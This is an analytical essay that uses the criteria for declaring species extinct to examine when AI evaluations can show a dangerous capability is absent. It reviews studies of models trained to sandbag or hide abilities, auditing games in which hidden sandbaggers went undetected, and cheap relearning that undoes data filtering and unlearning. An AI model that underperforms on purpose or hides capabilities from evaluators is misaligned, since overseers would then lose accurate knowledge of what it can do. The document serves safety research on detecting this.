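When every trial fails, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the success rate by dividing three by the number of trials. The model got all two hundred virology questions wrong, so the testers could conclude only that it would get fewer than about 1.5% (3/200) of such questions right if they asked them in the same way.

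Doctors and engineers have used this kind of bound for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 medical paper that urged doctors to report an upper bound on the rate of complications that had not yet occurred, because a surgeon with no deaths so far has not shown that the operation carries no risk. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) makes the same point with simulations. If the true rate is 1 in 200, about one in every 150 runs of 1,000 trials will contain no successes, and an estimate from that run alone would be zero.

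"95% confidence", in the sense Alroy warned about, means that if the rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a clean run of this length would happen at most 5% of the time. Concluding that there is a 95% chance the rate is lower would also require a starting probability.

The trials have to be independent, and test prompts often aren't. Writers tend to produce them in families by rewording a template, and a model that fails on one version will probably fail on the next. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones. Kaur calls this a rough guide, but ignoring the correlation always makes a clean result look stronger than it is.

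*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) turns this arithmetic into a formal test. The testers choose a safety threshold, such as 1 in 1,000, and presume that the model's success rate is at least that high. They reject this presumption only if the results would be very unlikely at such a rate. Like the IUCN's rule, this puts the burden of proof on whoever claims absence.

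A model can pass this test even if testers have seen it do the dangerous thing. If it succeeds once, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 2,995 to support the same claim that its success rate is below 1 in 1,000. So "absent" here means that the rate is below the threshold. An IUCN assessor who saw one living curlew could not list the species as Extinct, however rare it was.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a method in which testers keep a running comparison between a rate at the threshold and a lower one, and stop when the results favour one strongly enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than fixing the number in advance, for the same guarantee.

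The paper also gives corrections for testing several capabilities at once. If a developer runs ten independent tests at 95% confidence on a model that is exactly at the threshold for all ten capabilities, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly clear it. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each test then has to meet 99.5% confidence, which takes about 5,300 trials without a success if the threshold is a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

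Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. An underpowered test has too few trials to be likely to support its claim even when the claim is true. The models may have lacked the capabilities, but these evaluations were too small to support that conclusion.

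Kaur's comparison of eight public test suites supports this. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so finding no harmful outcomes on any one suite cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, though seven of the eight are large enough to rule out 1 in 100. Readers often can't check the calculations. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

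Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. Suppose a model does something harmful either once in 100 prompts or once in 200. Then 520 prompts without a harmful response multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If the two possible rates are instead once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3. Tests of this size can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

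### Why the bound says nothing about better methods

Three thousand failures under one method show that the method rarely works on that model. A different prompt might work half the time. Kaur stresses that a success rate describes the combination of model, procedure, scoring and prompt sampling, so changing the procedure can change the rate without changing the model. Finding no successes with one poor procedure is almost no evidence that the model would fail under every procedure, because a capable model would probably have failed too.

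Records and Surveys has separate inputs for the chance of seeing the capability under the tested conditions and the share of conditions covered. Repeating a test thousands of times can bring the first close to 1, but it doesn't increase the second. Suppose one way of prompting covers 30% of the conditions under which the capability might show. The detection probability then stays at or below 0.3, however many trials are run. If the capability was initially judged equally likely to be present or absent, a failed search can't raise the probability that it is absent above 0.59.

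*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an example of a conclusion that repeated testing does support. If a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, we can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from the same set. But real tasks don't come from that set, and the model may do much better on them.

Testers can try more conditions, but the number of trials they need rises quickly. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that estimating a model's performance in m unrelated environments generally takes a number of trials proportional to m, so a hundred environments take about a hundred times as many trials as one. If the environments overlap enough for one well-chosen set of test questions to represent them all, the number of trials grows far more slowly.

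They also prove a harsher result about claims that a model gets every case right. Without some assumption about how the model works, all its errors could fall in a few cases that nobody tests. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model that fails in all but a few cases. For example, a model might give dangerous help only when the prompt contains a particular 40-digit string of zeros and ones. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings, so a million random guesses would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the right one.

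Most capabilities are probably not that isolated. A model that can answer a virology question in one wording can usually answer it in a similar one, and testers can infer something from a sample only because of this regularity. But they have to assume it holds for wordings nobody has tried, because the trials can't establish that it does.

Even when the test matches real use perfectly, a success rate below 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough. Testers need 2,995 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, an attacker who made the same number of attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. That would help the attacker only if they could tell which attempt worked. Someone breaking into a computer knows at once whether they got in, but someone with 2,995 protocols for growing a virus, one of which is correct,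 would have to try them in a laboratory.

For very rare harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger sets of prompts. A developer might be comparing two possible rates of harm, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 independent trials that find no harm cannot double the odds in favour of the lower one. Kaur advises developers in that position to say that failed tests can't settle the question at any feasible scale, and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

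## How often tests miss capabilities that models have

Ecologists measure how well a search detects a species in places where they know it lives, and for a missing species they borrow the figure from a similar one. In *When is an "Extinct" Species Really Extinct?* (2008), Scott, Ramsey and colleagues did this for the ivory-billed woodpecker in Arkansas. They assumed that an observer walking a straight line effectively covers 25 metres on each side, and that one standing still covers a radius of 50 metres. These distances are similar to those known for the pileated woodpecker, another large woodpecker common in the same area.

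With these distances, one winter's search of the most promising tracts had about a 50% chance of finding a lone bird, and two winters had about a 75% chance. Across the whole study area, which was eight times as large as the tracts, the same effort had a 93% chance of finding at least one bird if 20 were present, but only a 12% chance if there was just one. So the chance of detection depends on how common the species is as well as on the method. All these figures are too high if ivory-bills are shyer than pileated woodpeckers.

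This kind of calibration can show that even a large survey was far too small. For the oloma'o, a Hawaiian thrush, the effective detection distance is 23 metres, so one count covers about a sixth of a hectare in a range of 1,600 hectares. By Scott and colleagues' formula, surveyors would need about 8,700 separate counts for a 90% chance of recording a lone bird. The whole Hawaiian survey had 9,940 stations for the forests of five islands. For most of the missing birds that Scott and colleagues examined, surveyors would have needed ten to a hundred times as much effort to support a claim of extinction.

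AI testers rarely have a known case to check their methods against, as bird surveyors do with the pileated woodpecker, so they create one. They take a model with some ability, train it not to show that ability by default, and see whether other people's methods bring it out. Researchers call the result a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments.

### Models built to hide an ability

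In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform like much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. When the researchers had no good examples but could tell good answers from bad ones, rewarding the good ones often recovered most of the ability.

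But when they used examples that were often wrong, the model stayed below its true level no matter how many they used. This matters for dangerous capabilities because testers may be unable to write or recognise a correct example of something no human has done, such as designing a new kind of pathogen.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a method that needs no examples and works by adding small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. These changes usually make a model worse, but they can also disrupt whatever is holding an ability back. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of single attempts raised a sandbagging model's score by more than any attempt raised the score of the same model working normally.

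That apparent detection probability did not carry over to models that were much better at hiding their capabilities. A year later, a team from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tried similar noise on such models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were underperforming and 4% on tasks where they were not. By comparison, noise had typically doubled the scores of models that had only been told to do badly.

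The same thing has since happened with other methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden knowledge can be extracted fairly easily from earlier test models, but much less easily from a newer one. A detection rate therefore depends partly on the test model.

### Auditors against sandbagging models

Taylor and colleagues' main experiment was a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other team, the auditors, had to identify the ones that did. The first team also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors.

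The teams played a trial round with simpler models and then a final game in two phases. Both phases used the same five models, but the auditors could train them only in the second.

| Round | Auditors' time | Main methods | Sandbagging models caught | Ordinary models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, prompting | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | Transcripts, prompting, probes of internal activity | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
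| Final, second phase | 80 person-hours | Further training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase of the final game, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two models trained to hide their abilities. Its builders had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

The false alarms are at least as worrying. The auditors had a small reference model that they knew was honest. One of the five models, Yew, was a copy of it, padded to look larger, and the auditors put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. They expected a larger model to do better and saw its ordinary failures as suspicious. (Their stated confidence was probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% to count as catching a sandbagger.)

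Training in the second phase exposed Cedar and cleared one of the ordinary models. But the auditors stopped suspecting Oak, the other sandbagger, which underperformed only on hacking challenges. They had run out of time to train it on those challenges, and training it on other tasks revealed nothing. When the researchers trained Oak on hacking challenges after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. A survey team can miss a species in the same way if it has a trap that works but doesn't set it in the valley where the species lives.

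Someone who wants to know whether a capability is present can take some comfort from these results, because catching a sandbagger is harder than getting it to perform. An auditor looking for sandbagging has to explain why a score went up, but a developer testing for a dangerous capability mainly needs to know how high it can go. Judged by that second standard, the methods did very differently:

- Training on one correct example of the task itself fully recovered the hidden ability in both sandbagging models.
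- Training on a different task worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not on Oak.
- Prompting was unreliable, and some ordinary models gained more from it than Cedar did.
- Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered nothing from either.

The last result is awkward for developers, who often test for dangerous capabilities using "helpful-only" versions of their models. Earlier experiments had sometimes recovered hidden abilities this way, though often with training data closer to the test. Removing refusals still keeps them from hiding a capability, but it may do little about a model that answers willingly but badly.

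Even when training succeeded, it overstated a model's hidden ability. Training Oak on one example raised its score by about 35 points, but supplying its password raised it by only 13. The rest of the gain was presumably ordinary improvement. Overstating is the safer error when the aim is to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

### Looking for signs of sandbagging in the answers

Other researchers have tried to detect sandbagging from a model's answers alone, which would help outsiders who can't train the model. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that this is hard because sandbagging means performing below the model's ability, which the tester may not know.

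*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from educational testing, using the answers of up to 192 models to estimate how hard each test item was. A model that passes hard items and fails easy ones stands out, even if its total score looks normal. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should behave as cautiously as possible, and set their check for this pattern to flag 10% of normal models.

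The check flagged 90% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour in only one category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a particular phrase triggered the change. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour on every item, because a uniformly more cautious model looks like a different but normal model. Adding a comparison with the model's past results raised detection to 94–97% in all three cases. However, a second check can only add false alarms, and this one can't be used on a new model, which has no past results.

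These are the highest detection rates in any of the recent tests, but they come from the easiest kind of case, in which the models were following an instruction in the prompt and had not been trained to avoid detection. The test also counted refusing a harmful request as passing, and a method that detects a model acting safer than usual may not detect one acting less capable.

Asking the model directly seems worse. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to five ordinary models and five known sandbaggers, including Cedar and Oak. Three of the ordinary models gave no false confessions. Llama-3.1-8B gave six, and Llama-3.3-70B, the model Cedar and Oak were made from, gave three, so a confession from Cedar would be weak evidence.

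Another check comes from clinics that test whether patients are faking memory loss. On questions with four options, someone who knows nothing will be right about a quarter of the time. Someone who scores well below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform shift towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the check misses them.

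### What testers miss when nobody is hiding anything

The ordinary models in the auditing game also improved with training. One of them gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions after seeing a single worked example. The earlier test had failed to bring out that ability, even though nobody had hidden it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a more dramatic case. In a 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first team would have been badly wrong to argue from its result that the model lacked the ability.

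Since then, evaluators have studied computing budgets most closely. They usually measure these in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the test when the model reaches the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the limits on five standard tests for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It also let the models submit answers repeatedly.

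| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Yes, for all six models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For most models |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly for the two oldest models |
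| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | No, for all six models |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as levelled off if it was rising by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens when the test stopped. Individual models differed widely from the averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual limits on those tests are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests when the limit rises from one million to ten million tokens.

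The results also depend on whether the model is told if its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with this feedback after each attempt and 8.3 points without it. Attackers get such feedback immediately in cybersecurity but not in biology, so tests with low limits may miss more capabilities in cybersecurity. However, the medical test is the only one of the five close to biology, and it involves no laboratory work.

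In cybersecurity, scores often kept rising up to the highest token limits tried. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at AISI's results on 71 hacking challenges, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from higher limits. The average attempt at the 50 million limit cost around $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

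Longer attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill. AISI estimates that one of the simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish this attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit could not have found that ability in any of them.

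A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of hacking tasks that one recent model could complete with an 80% success rate from about 40 minutes of a person's time to about four hours. AISI calls the 2.5 million limit relatively low and says it used that limit partly to compare models.

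These gains may be smaller elsewhere. AISI's study with Irregular notes that on some software tasks, scores may not keep rising with budget. This is suggested by results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. On HealthBench, every model's scores levelled off within the test's usual limit. Even there, McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different set-up might produce larger gains, so a flat curve shows only that a larger budget will not help with the same set-up.

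Newer models also tend to make better use of a large budget, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. An unchanged test can therefore get worse at detecting capabilities. Bird surveyors don't have this problem, because a woodpecker is about as easy to see now as it was ten years ago.

### Whether any of these figures is a detection probability

The best candidate is training on a correct example of the task, which worked on both of Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models. But two successes are very little evidence that the method is reliable, because one that works only 22% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time. If we start from even odds that a capability is present, one failed search with such a method raises the probability that it is absent to only 56%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of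 auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

More models would narrow the range, but they would still be models that someone had built to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think it may be easier to draw out the full abilities of their models than those of a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because that model might resist. Their models may also be harder to catch, because the builders trained the behaviour in directly, while a model that had to work out when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

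Abilities hidden by accident vary more in what it takes to reveal them. One good example can be enough to unlock a locked model, but the models that failed The Last Ones at low limits needed more tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo needed better tools. Success at unlocking planted abilities is therefore almost no evidence of how often testers choose too small a budget or the wrong tools, which are probably the more common mistakes.

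Natural cases would be better for calibration, but researchers have few of them. Greenblatt and colleagues built locked models because they knew of only a few natural failures of elicitation, and Finke and colleagues still say that natural examples of models withholding what they know are limited. The known cases are also a biased sample. People write about GPT-4 Turbo going from 5% to 100% because the jump was so large, and nobody publishes a list of cases where better scaffolding made no difference. Scheffers and colleagues' list of rediscovered species had the same bias. McFadyen and colleagues partly avoid it by reporting the tests on which a larger budget barely helped.

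The budget studies can at least give an upper limit on the detection probability. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks (an invented figure) within 50 million tokens, including 8% of the set that it solves only after the first 10 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have found 52 of the 60 percentage points, or about 87% of what the model could do. If scores are still rising at 50 million, the model can solve more than 60% of the tasks, so the test found less than 87% of what it can do. An evaluator could therefore use 87% as the upper limit for the shorter test, but not as its actual detection probability.

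Kaur's positive control, a run on a reference model known to have the capability, could give a more realistic figure if that model were much like the new one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sensibly requires a reference model to keep its general ability as it is built, because results from a damaged model would be weak evidence about capable ones. The reference model must also have the dangerous capability, which is a harder condition to meet because a developer testing for that capability may not have such a model.

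OpenAI now knows that one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, can carry out a browser attack. The attack took 29 hours to appear, and nobody had planted the ability. OpenAI could run its older, shorter tests on Astra many times and report how often they reveal that the model can carry out such attacks. Astra would be only one natural case, and later models may differ from it as ivory-bills differ from pileated woodpeckers, but the results would measure how often those tests miss an ability that a model is known to have.

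## Evidence of absence that does not come from searching

Nobody knows how likely a pitfall trap is to catch a Christmas Island shrew, or how likely a set of biology questions is to reveal that a model could help make a weapon. When we can only guess the probability of detection, evidence that doesn't depend on it is useful. If a fire burned the only wood where a beetle species lived, the species is probably extinct, even if nobody has looked for it since.

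### The Threats Model

IUCN's Threats Model estimates the probability of extinction, P(E), from the threats a species faced. Keith, Butchart and colleagues, in *Inferring extinctions I* (2017), ask assessors for two probabilities. P(local) is the probability that the threats were severe and prolonged enough to wipe out the species in the places they reached. P(spatial) is the probability that the threats reached the species' whole range. Multiplying the two gives P(E).

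To estimate P(local), IUCN suggests looking at what the same threats have done before. For example, the species may have vanished from one area soon after a predator arrived, or the threats may have wiped out a related species with a similar size, diet or breeding site. P(spatial) depends on where the threats occurred and on how well anyone knows the limits of the species' range.

Suppose a lizard lived on one island and on an islet just offshore. Rats, which have wiped out similar lizards nearby, reached the island, so experts put P(local) at 0.95. They aren't sure about the islet and put P(spatial) at 0.90. P(E) is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, which is enough for the Possibly Extinct tag but not for Extinct. If someone then finds rats all over the islet, P(spatial) might rise to 0.98 and P(E) to 0.93. Nobody has searched for the lizard, only for rats, which are much easier to find.

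If the lowest plausible values for the lizard were 0.85 and 0.70, the lower end of the range for P(E) would be about 0.60.

These estimates are subjective, so Keith and colleagues ask several experts to draw an argument map before making them. The map sets out the reasons for thinking the species extinct, the objections, and the evidence for each. For the shrew, one reason would be that some of the same introduced animals probably also wiped out the island's pipistrelle, a tiny bat last recorded in 2009. An objection would be that Blyth's flying fox, the last native mammal left on the island according to Mongabay (2025), has survived them. This objection seems weak because a large fruit bat is a poor guide to the fate of a shrew, but readers can see it on the map and judge it differently.

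The experts have to judge the threats without using the sighting record. Otherwise they might rate the rats as deadly because nobody has seen the lizard for decades, and the missing sightings would count twice, once in each model. This is hard in practice, because the experts already know that the species is missing. And when they point out that it disappeared from one area after a predator arrived, they are relying on a small search that failed to find it there.

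IUCN wants both kinds of evidence because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. The shrew's 96.3% depends on uncertain detection probabilities, but an argument about cats and parasites doesn't. Such an argument can also raise P(E) when more searching cannot. If all surveys share a blind spot of 0.2, no number of failed surveys can raise P(E) from 0.5 to more than 0.83. Starting from the lizard's 0.855, the same surveys could raise it to about 0.97. IUCN doesn't combine the two models this way and normally uses the lower result, so the calculation only illustrates how much independent evidence can add.

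Evidence from threats can also mislead when nobody checks it by searching. Rabor was wrong about P(spatial) for the Cebu flowerpecker, because a patch of forest was still standing.

### What could make a capability absent

An AI developer could likewise ask whether a cause was strong enough to prevent or destroy the capability, and whether it covered every way the model could have acquired it. The possible causes are that the model is too small or lacks the simpler skills the task needs, that its training data never included the relevant material, or that later training deleted the relevant knowledge.

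Developers can train a model twice, with and without the supposed cause, and compare the results. This gives them a large advantage over ecologists, who cannot rerun the history of Christmas Island without the rats.

### Small models and missing skills

Some models are plainly too small for some tasks. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained language models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller models were too weak for medical exam questions to give meaningful scores. Even the largest did badly when trained on ordinary web text instead of educational text.

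This argument is of little use to the leading developers, whose models are far larger. It is also unreliable for specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. The largest had 3 billion parameters, which is small for a chatbot, but such models are already useful in biotechnology and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. A parameter count is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also describes the model's training data.

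No one can say at what model size a given ability appears. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says the general relationship between a model's design, its training data and its emergent abilities is unclear. An estimate of P(local) for "too small" would therefore be close to a guess, except for models far smaller than any in which the ability has been seen.

The argument from component skills has a different weakness. If growing a virus requires planning a long series of laboratory steps, a model that can't plan them can't do it. But the evidence that the model can't plan is that it failed another test. Sandbagging, or anything else that could hide the dangerous capability from tests, could also hide the ability to plan.

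Testing component skills still helps, because testers have plenty of correct examples of harmless planning to train the model on and may lack them for the dangerous task itself. If a model still can't plan after that training, the case that it can't grow a virus is fairly strong. But this testing should probably count as better searching rather than a second kind of evidence.

### Removing the material from the training data

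A developer can remove text that would teach a model the dangerous capability from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total.

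The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

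The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas existing safeguards that developers add after the main training fail within several hundred. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 for an attacker who has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a model.

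Such relearning is a problem for anyone who publishes a model's weights, but it isn't evidence that the filtered models already had the capability. The attackers taught it to them by supplying the missing material. Similarly, being able to bring a new population of a species to an island doesn't mean the species had survived there.

Rathi and Radford removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

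The ratio is useful because it expresses the effect of filtering as a loss of scale. The filter made the largest model about as weak on one subject as a tiny model. The exact figure needs some caution because the models spanned only about two orders of magnitude of computing power, and a ratio of 7,000 seems to require extrapolating well below the smallest model.

Maiwald and colleagues got weaker results with proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and at 3 billion parameters this lowered the models' scores for predicting the effects of viral mutations by 0.124 on average. But the filtered models still improved with size, by 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, presumably because proteins from other organisms contain some information that applies to viruses. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, the drop was only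 0.018. The unfiltered model may have been too poor at predicting influenza mutations for its score to fall much. Either way, a developer could hardly cite the filter as evidence that its model was bad at predicting them.

Training on the removed proteins restored the capability lost through filtering. The table gives the computing cost in dollars, using the rate that Maiwald and colleagues apply to their largest model.

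| Model size (parameters) | Cost of restoring prediction of viral sequences | Cost of restoring prediction of viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | About $1 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The cost rises steeply with size, so it might be substantial for a much larger model, though nobody has tested one.

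All these experiments compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so they can give a decent estimate of P(local), at least for the sizes tested. P(spatial) is harder to estimate, because the filter has to catch everything from which a model could learn the capability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless material that passes a filter.

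A filtered model can also get the missing knowledge after training, by reading it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model, so the extra danger may be limited. Still, the result shows that filtering is evidence about what a model knows, while a capability also includes what the model can do with text it looks up.

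### Training a model to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to delete knowledge a model already has. Of the three causes, it is the closest counterpart to extinction, since a small or filtered model may never have had the capability. Testers can record that the model has the capability before the developer tries to destroy it, much as naturalists recorded the shrew in the 1890s. That record also makes it more reasonable to presume that the capability is present than it would be for a new model.

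Unlearning also works like extinction if it destroys the knowledge, but not if it only stops the model from showing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives the usual standard for success, which is that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the material. This suggests that a good test is to train both models on harmless, unrelated data. The retrained model has no forgotten knowledge to recover, so if that knowledge comes back in the unlearned model, it must still have been there after unlearning.

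O'Brien and colleagues ran a version of this test. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well. The researchers then trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, the circuit-broken models can't have learned about them from the articles either.

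Other experiments give similar results. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes unlearning a set of facts from a 3-billion-parameter model, then training the model on 10% or 30% of those facts and testing it on the rest. The model recovered a substantial share of the rest, and in most cases even unrelated training brought some facts back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, cites an attack that recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge just by adding optimised strings of characters to the prompt.

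*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller but more direct experiment, in which researchers edited a model to suppress a secret it had memorised. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. The unedited model took two steps to reach the same level of confidence, so editing had made almost no difference to the speed. A fast return does not prove that the secret was still in the model, because the training material contained it. But a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, also detected the secret perfectly in the edited model throughout.

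Recovery tests can also give false positives. The *SoK* survey warns that one kind of attack, which feeds the model optimised numbers in place of words, is so powerful that it can produce knowledge the model never had. Testers who use it also need to try it on a model that was never trained on the material.

Most of the evidence therefore indicates that current unlearning suppresses knowledge without removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports a similar view of safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. In the terms of the Threats Model, unlearning has the right form but a low P(local). It may be best compared to habitat loss, since missing mammals were most likely to reappear when habitat loss had caused their decline.

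*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a much more robust variant, which trains a new model, starting from random numbers, to copy an unlearned model's answers. The copy resisted relearning significantly more than the unlearned model did, in both language and arithmetic. The researchers also trained two models to imitate a third that had never had the ability. Retraining easily restored the ability in the model that had started with it, but not in the one that had started from random numbers. So two models can give much the same answers while only one still contains the knowledge, and a test of answers alone may not distinguish them.

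Copying works, though, because the developer builds a new model that never acquires the capability instead of destroying the capability in the old one. That makes it closer to filtering than to extinction.

### What a two-source rule would demand

A rule modelled on IUCN's would let a developer declare a dangerous capability absent only if a thorough search had failed to find it and there was an independent reason to expect its absence, each strong enough on its own. Under this rule, OpenAI's four biology tests of Astra would count as one source of evidence, and running more tests of this kind would not add a second.

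To use filtering as the other source, a developer would have to describe the filter well enough for an outsider to estimate both probabilities. The developer would have to state how much text the filter removed, from which subjects and languages, and how often it missed something. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had judged the result. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still reported that the documents published with models often omit how much data was filtered.

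The developer would also need to train pairs of smaller models, with and without the material, to show that removing it makes a difference. This seems affordable. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on eight chips, and O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Extrapolating from small pairs to a much larger model is a weakness, but a developer could at least report whether the filter's effect grows or shrinks as models get larger.

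A developer that relies on unlearning would have to show that the treated model recovers the ability no faster than a model that never saw the material learns it, whether the two are trained on unrelated data or on part of that material. Most current methods would fail this test. A developer that relies on the model's small size would have to publish the scores of larger and smaller models of the same kind and show that the new model is well below the size at which the ability appears.

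Any such claim would have to state its conditions. A filtered model may lack a capability when it runs on the developer's servers without a search tool, but gain it for less than $100 once someone can download the weights.

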